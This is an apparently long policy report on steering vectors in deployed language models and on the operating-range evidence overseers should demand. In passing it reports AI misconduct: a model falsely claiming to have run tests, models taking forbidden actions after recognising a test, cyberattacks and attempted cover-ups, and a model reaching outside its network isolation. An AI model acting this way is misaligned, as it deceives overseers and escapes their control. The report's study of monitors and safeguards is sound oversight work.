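When Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build highly capable AI. The first version of the system card said Anthropic would make the model less effective on requests about work such as designing the pipelines that train large models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the card listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods, the last of which trains a small addition to the weights. Anthropic would not tell users when it was limiting the model.

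In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Mowshowitz called this a serious mistake and noted that Anthropic fixed it within 48 hours of a massive negative reaction. A classifier still screens for such requests, but Anthropic now openly sends them to a weaker model. Anthropic's own apps show users which model answered. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to take over.

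This tells us that a leading company considered steering vectors ready for use in a product. But the list of methods does not show how many requests Anthropic steered, if any, and Anthropic has not published the layer, strength or test results. The use was also unusual because its purpose was to damage the model's abilities. The usual capability budget would have applied only to requests outside the restricted topics, including any that the classifier flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000, a million such requests produce 1,000 secretly weakened answers. Anthropic acknowledges that it favored broad coverage over precision in these classifiers to launch sooner. With an open fallback, users can at least notice such errors and complain.

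Hidden steering would also make outside tests harder to interpret. Someone testing Fable 5 on AI research could have measured a deliberately weakened model and reported the result as its real ability.

Anthropic has contributed to other steering methods that could suit a product, such as activation capping, but Lu and colleagues tested this method on open models. Companies may well steer other products without announcing it, and an outsider who sees only the text would struggle to tell a steered model from one with a different prompt or training.

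### How much outsiders can learn from the reports

The system cards provide evidence that no academic study can. They show that simple contrastive vectors can change a frontier model's behaviour at strengths that leave its writing intact, in tests that inform the decision whether to release the model. This makes it less likely that steering works only in small models.

These reports are much weaker evidence about the range of settings over which steering works. Since the 2024 study, they have mostly described what happened at a chosen setting, so we don't know at what point quality starts to fail. Outside researchers can't find that point themselves because they have no access to the models' weights or activations. They can repeat the method on open models, but a different result there would not show that the original was wrong.

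The company also decides what to publish and what to keep available. When Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on June 11, it replaced the description of the hidden safeguard and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with that safeguard. The new version lists these changes, but readers of the current card alone will not learn how Anthropic had assessed the steered product.

The experiments also vary from card to card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, analyzes the model's internals by reading activations, without steering them. Its main tool is the natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a sentence. In one coding session, an early version of the model wrote that its second strategy had won decisively in its test runs. It had not run any tests, and the translated activations described an invented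 experiment.

Such readings can show that a model represents something, but not that the representation caused its behaviour. In some transcripts from the same card, the model appeared to recognise a test and behaved well, while in others it appeared to do so but took a forbidden action anyway, apparently because it believed that nothing was real. Awareness of testing can therefore make test results look better or worse than behaviour in real use, and we can't tell which effect is larger by counting how often awareness occurs.

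In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) criticises the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Readings of the model's internals linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. A steering experiment with good controls is one of the few ways to estimate the direction and size of this effect.

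### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) described the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. For years the team mainly sought a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

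The main reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

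The post's opening summary does not list steering among its priorities. Steering fits best with the search for causes, because researchers can suppress a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes. For this, they need a steering strength that works on a limited set of transcripts, which is much easier to find than a range of strengths that is safe for every user. To catch problems as they happen, Anthropic relies more on translating activations into text. Monitors built on this method already run in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

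## What overseers should require before deployment

An overseer is anyone who can block a steered model's deployment, such as a regulator, a company's safety committee or a large customer. General AI rules already call for tests, records and stated limits, but they give little detail on what these should contain when someone edits a model's activations as it runs.

### What existing rules require

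The strictest parts of the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and they may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust.

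The documentation required by the European Commission's *Annex IV* comes closer to describing an operating range. It includes the system's version, the main design choices and their assumptions, any changes to a pre-trained model, signed and dated test reports, foreseeable unintended outcomes and a monitoring plan. Neither text names activation edits. A steering vector would plausibly count as a change to a pre-trained model, but a provider could describe it in one line without giving its layer or strength. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions more generally.

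These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only after "significant changes in their designs". An operator can add a steering vector, or double its strength, without changing the weights, and it is unclear whether that would count.

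General-purpose models have separate EU rules. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says these apply from August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

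That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it agree to assess these risks fully before release, and to run lighter evaluations at trigger points defined by, for example, time, computing power or user access. They must also reassess their safety framework if a safeguard has become materially less effective. This last requirement should apply when a company finds that steering has weakened a model's refusals, although none of these provisions mentions activation edits.

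Some company frameworks refer to safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", and its first guidelines cover training runs rather than finished products. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring as safeguards, but doesn't mention steering separately.

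### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Engineers who build automated vehicles and aircraft define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. In its guidance on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency expects developers to describe this domain with measurable parameters and to monitor whether inputs stay within it. For a camera system that finds runways, the parameters might include visibility, altitude and angle of approach.

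Nobody can chart all possible prompts the way engineers chart a flight envelope, but an operator can define the intended inputs by properties that a program can check, such as language, length, subject and whether the prompt contains an image. A category like "ordinary customer questions" is too vague, because no program can detect when a conversation has left it.

Run-time assurance helps when engineers can't fully verify a complex controller. They add a simpler fallback controller and a monitor that switches to it before the system reaches a dangerous state. Some F-16 fighter jets have such a system, which predicts collisions with the ground. If the pilot doesn't react in time, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control. Engineers can focus their checks on the monitor, the switching mechanism and the fallback, but the monitor must switch early enough for the fallback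 to work.

The fallback for a steered model could be the same model without steering, a fixed refusal or a human. If a monitor takes 20 tokens to detect repetition, the software has to withhold at least the latest 20 tokens from the user.

To handle updates, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with an AI medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the company will test and release each one. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the agreed tests. Other significant changes usually need a new application. The EU's required documents also include a description of "pre-determined changes", so a provider could include a similar plan for steering in that description.

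### A statement of operating range

An operating range is useful to an overseer only if someone has written it down in enough detail to test. The table lists what such a statement should contain. Its last column gives an example for a vector that makes an assistant explain household bills in plainer language. The vector, the assistant and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Why an overseer needs it | Invented example |
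|---|---|---|
| Model version and number format | Changes to the weights or their rounding can change the effect | Model P, release 3.2, 16-bit weights |
| Layer and tokens | The same dose has different effects at different depths | Layer 14 of 32; every token the model writes and none in the prompt |
| Vector | A vector rebuilt from other examples needs its own limits | Mean difference over 400 pairs of plain and technical answers; length 4; digital fingerprint of the file |
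| Dose limits | Raw strength means little without the length of the activations | α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5; typical activation length 40, so η is at most 0.15 |
| Intended inputs | Statistical results cover only inputs like those tested | Typed questions in English about household bills, up to 20 turns |
| Protected abilities | A score for the target behaviour can't reveal other losses | General knowledge, arithmetic and finishing an answer; lower confidence bound on each change no worse than −3 points |
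| Safety tests | Ability scores can stay level while refusals weaken | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks; harmful answers at most 2 points above the unsteered rate and at most 5% in total |
| Confidence level | A short run of clean tests proves little | 95% confidence, for all six strengths together, that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a serious error |
| Run-time monitor | Users will send inputs that nobody planned for | Checks language, subject and repetition every 20 tokens, before the user sees them |
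| Fallback | An alarm helps only if something safe follows it | Discard the answer and stored activations, then process the conversation again at α = 0 |
| Triggers for retesting | Test results describe the system as it was | A change to any item above, a new system prompt, a second vector, or alarms in over 1% of conversations in a week |

The example allows only six strengths, so nothing has to be proved about untested ones. Users of a style setting will hardly miss the intermediate values. The example also excludes negative strengths, which would need their own tests.

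The confidence claimed determines how many tests the operator needs. With one strength, the 3/n rule requires about 300 conversations without a serious error to support a 1% limit on the rate of such errors. With six strengths, the operator can divide the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally among them, which raises the requirement to 477 conversations per strength. The same 477 opening requests can be used at all six strengths, because dividing the risk remains valid even when the results are related. If the claims about abilities and harmful answers must hold at the same joint confidence, the 5% has to cover them too.

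Raj froze each setting before the final test and allowed no second choice after a failure, but a company could make many attempts in private and submit only the one that passed. To guard against this, an overseer can ask for the complete statement before releasing the final test questions, and for a record of every earlier attempt.

Developers seem more likely to leave out safety tests than any other item. Goyal and Daumé reviewed how 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks had checked for side effects. Eight checked fluency or general ability, but only two checked a closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. None tested whether that behaviour held up under jailbreaks or other unfamiliar prompts.

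The monitor also needs a measured error rate. Suppose 4% of conversations fall outside the intended inputs and the monitor catches 90% of those. The rest, 0.4% of all conversations, are steered outside the tested range, and the 1% claim does not cover them. If half of them failed, they would add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate.

An alarm without an automatic response can leave a fault running for hours. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a September incident in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network isolation. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours. Steering was not involved, but the same delay could affect a steered product. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop the output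 of research models within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not a researcher's own program includes a stop function. A fallback for steering should likewise work independently of the steering code.

The hypothetical fallback discards the stored activations because setting α to zero does not undo the changes steering has already made to them.

### Whether a range survives changes to the model

A company may retrain, compress or replace a model several times while offering the same product. There is little direct evidence on whether an operating range still holds after such changes, and most of it covers only the intended effect.

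The best evidence on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is that the honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B still worked on a copy trained on risky financial advice. This result does not show that the same limits still protected the copy's other abilities and its refusals. Fine-tuning can also move activations further from the wanted behaviour, so that a push that used to be strong enough is now too weak.

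Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and computing time. The strength sweeps described earlier don't directly show whether a range found in one format holds in another. Even if quantization left the effect of steering unchanged, the combined loss from both could exceed the capability budget. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 2 points and quantization lowers it by 1.5. If the losses add up, the total of 3.5 exceeds a 3-point budget that each change would meet alone. An operator who compares the steered 4-bit model with the unsteered 4-bit model would report a loss of only 2 points, so the statement has to name the baseline. Rounding may also matter more for adaptive rules, because a small measurement error can switch steering on or off when the activation is near a threshold.

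When a company replaces a model with one trained separately, it has to build a new vector. The numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning across models, so the old vector would point in an arbitrary direction in the new one. An update that continues training the same weights is less drastic, but it can still change the dose. If the typical activation length rises from 40 to 50, an added vector of length 8 falls from η = 0.20 to η = 0.16 even if α stays the same. Measuring the new length takes only a few minutes, and a large change is an early sign that the old tests no longer apply, though a small change doesn't show that they still do.

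Two vectors that are each within range can be out of range together. For small pushes, the side effects measured by KL divergence are

D = D₁ + D₂ + α₁α₂ v₁ᵀFv₂

D₁ and D₂ are the side effects of each push alone, and the last term depends on how much their effects on the output overlap. If each push alone causes a divergence of 0.01, the pair can cause anything from 0 to 0.04, with 0.02 if their effects do not overlap. Two vectors at right angles can still have overlapping effects, because F measures their effects on the output, not the angle between them.

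Testing steering vectors one at a time doesn't show what happens when two are used together. Raj measured how steering one behaviour changed others, but never steered two at once. Skifstad and colleagues steered towards two topics at once, football and church, and found that equal internal targets produced very unequal results. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten vectors with six strengths each form 45 pairs and 1,620 combinations of two strengths, not counting groups of three or more vectors. An overseer can reasonably allow one vector at a time, plus a short list of combinations that have each been tested.

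When the weights or number format change, the safest rule on present evidence is to repeat the final tests with the same vector and strengths. A plan like the medical one could make this routine. For example, it could allow a move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights if the steered model passes the original tests again, and require a new application for anything else.

### Whether to approve steering at all

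An overseer could allow steering only as a test tool. Companies already use it to check whether a model behaves differently when it is less aware of being tested. No user sees the steered output, so broken text or weaker refusals do little direct harm. The main danger is that weak or badly aimed steering leaves a problem hidden and the company releases the model partly on that evidence. Testers therefore need to use matched control vectors and report the steering strength, but they don't need to find a range of strengths that is safe for every user. Internal use can also escape the usual review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers externally released models but only some internal uses.

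Another option is to prefer prompting or training to steering. In *RealControlBench* and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, good prompts usually achieved more than steering or did less damage. Developers also have far more experience with both prompting and training. But both have side effects. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the training data alone seems to have weakened refusals. Training also can't be turned off the way a steering vector can.

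Users can weaken a prompt by writing text that contradicts it. Steering adds no text to contradict. However, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its steered answers more than four times as often when an instruction told it to return to the subject, so users might learn to weaken steering in similar ways.

The most defensible general policy is to approve steering with limits, and only if it shows an advantage over the alternatives. The applicant should put the best available prompt through the same tests. If the prompt achieves the same effect with no more damage, the overseer has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of editing activations. Judging by the summaries that Braun and colleagues tested, this requirement would rule out many uses in large models but leave room for steering in small ones, and for combining a prompt with weak steering.

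Banning steering from products would be simpler to enforce. The case for a ban is strongest when the steering is hidden, because outsiders can't tell what they are testing, and when developers won't give testers the access they need.

### Who should run the tests

The developer has to do most of the early work, because searching over layers and steering strengths takes thousands of runs and close knowledge of the model, but someone else should run the final tests. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of the experts, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

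The EU code requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company can claim an exemption if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The second exemption is risky for steered models because the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, which can miss a loss of safety. An overseer should not accept the unsteered model's record as evidence that the steered model is safe.

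Governments are gaining powers to make companies cooperate. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors. White & Case notes that the office now also supervises certain systems built by the makers of general-purpose models. In California, OpenAI has backed one bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors.

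The right to test is worth little without suitable access. The table shows what each further level adds.

| Access | What outside testers can check |
|---|---|
| Text, with control of the steering strength | Complete answers, jailbreaks and comparison with prompting |
| Probabilities of tokens | The linear range and changes in unrelated predictions |
| Activations, with the ability to add vectors | The true dose, matched control vectors and the monitor's accuracy |
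| Gradients, or the weights themselves | Attacks optimized against the steered model; with the weights, also retests after quantization or fine-tuning |

Testers must at least be able to control the steering strength, because they need the unsteered model to find out what steering changed. This control also protects them from hidden steering, like the safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5. For any of the first three levels, the company can keep its weights and run the model itself while testers submit prompts and vectors. Testers must then be able to confirm that they are testing the version users will get, which they can do by comparing a sample of answers and token probabilities from the two.

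### Style settings and safety measures

The evidence an overseer requires should depend on what happens when steering fails. If a vector that steers the model toward plain language stops working, the user gets a more technical answer. The operator can accept a 1% failure rate for such a setting, let users choose among tested strengths, and turn the steering off in doubtful cases.

Even a style vector needs the full set of safety tests, because a vector built for a harmless purpose can still have side effects like those of Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector.

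When steering serves as a safety measure and the monitor finds something unusual, the system should refuse the request, send it to a different safeguard or wait for a person to review it. Turning off a vector that makes the model refuse dangerous requests would remove the protection at that point. For the same reason, a gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts, like the one in COBRAS, suits a style setting better than a safety measure.

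The permitted failure rate should be lower too, perhaps 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show. Neither the 3/n rule nor conformal risk control covers attackers who search for failures, so the applicant also needs results from attacks, run by people or programs, that use knowledge of the steering to adapt to it, as in the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer.

An overseer should also not count a steering vector as a fully separate layer of defence. If steering and a filter each stop 90% of harmful requests, only 1% get through when they fail independently, but if both rely on the same internal signs of danger, they may miss the same requests, and as many as 10% could get through. The applicant can measure this overlap by running the same attacks with steering alone, with the filter alone and with both.
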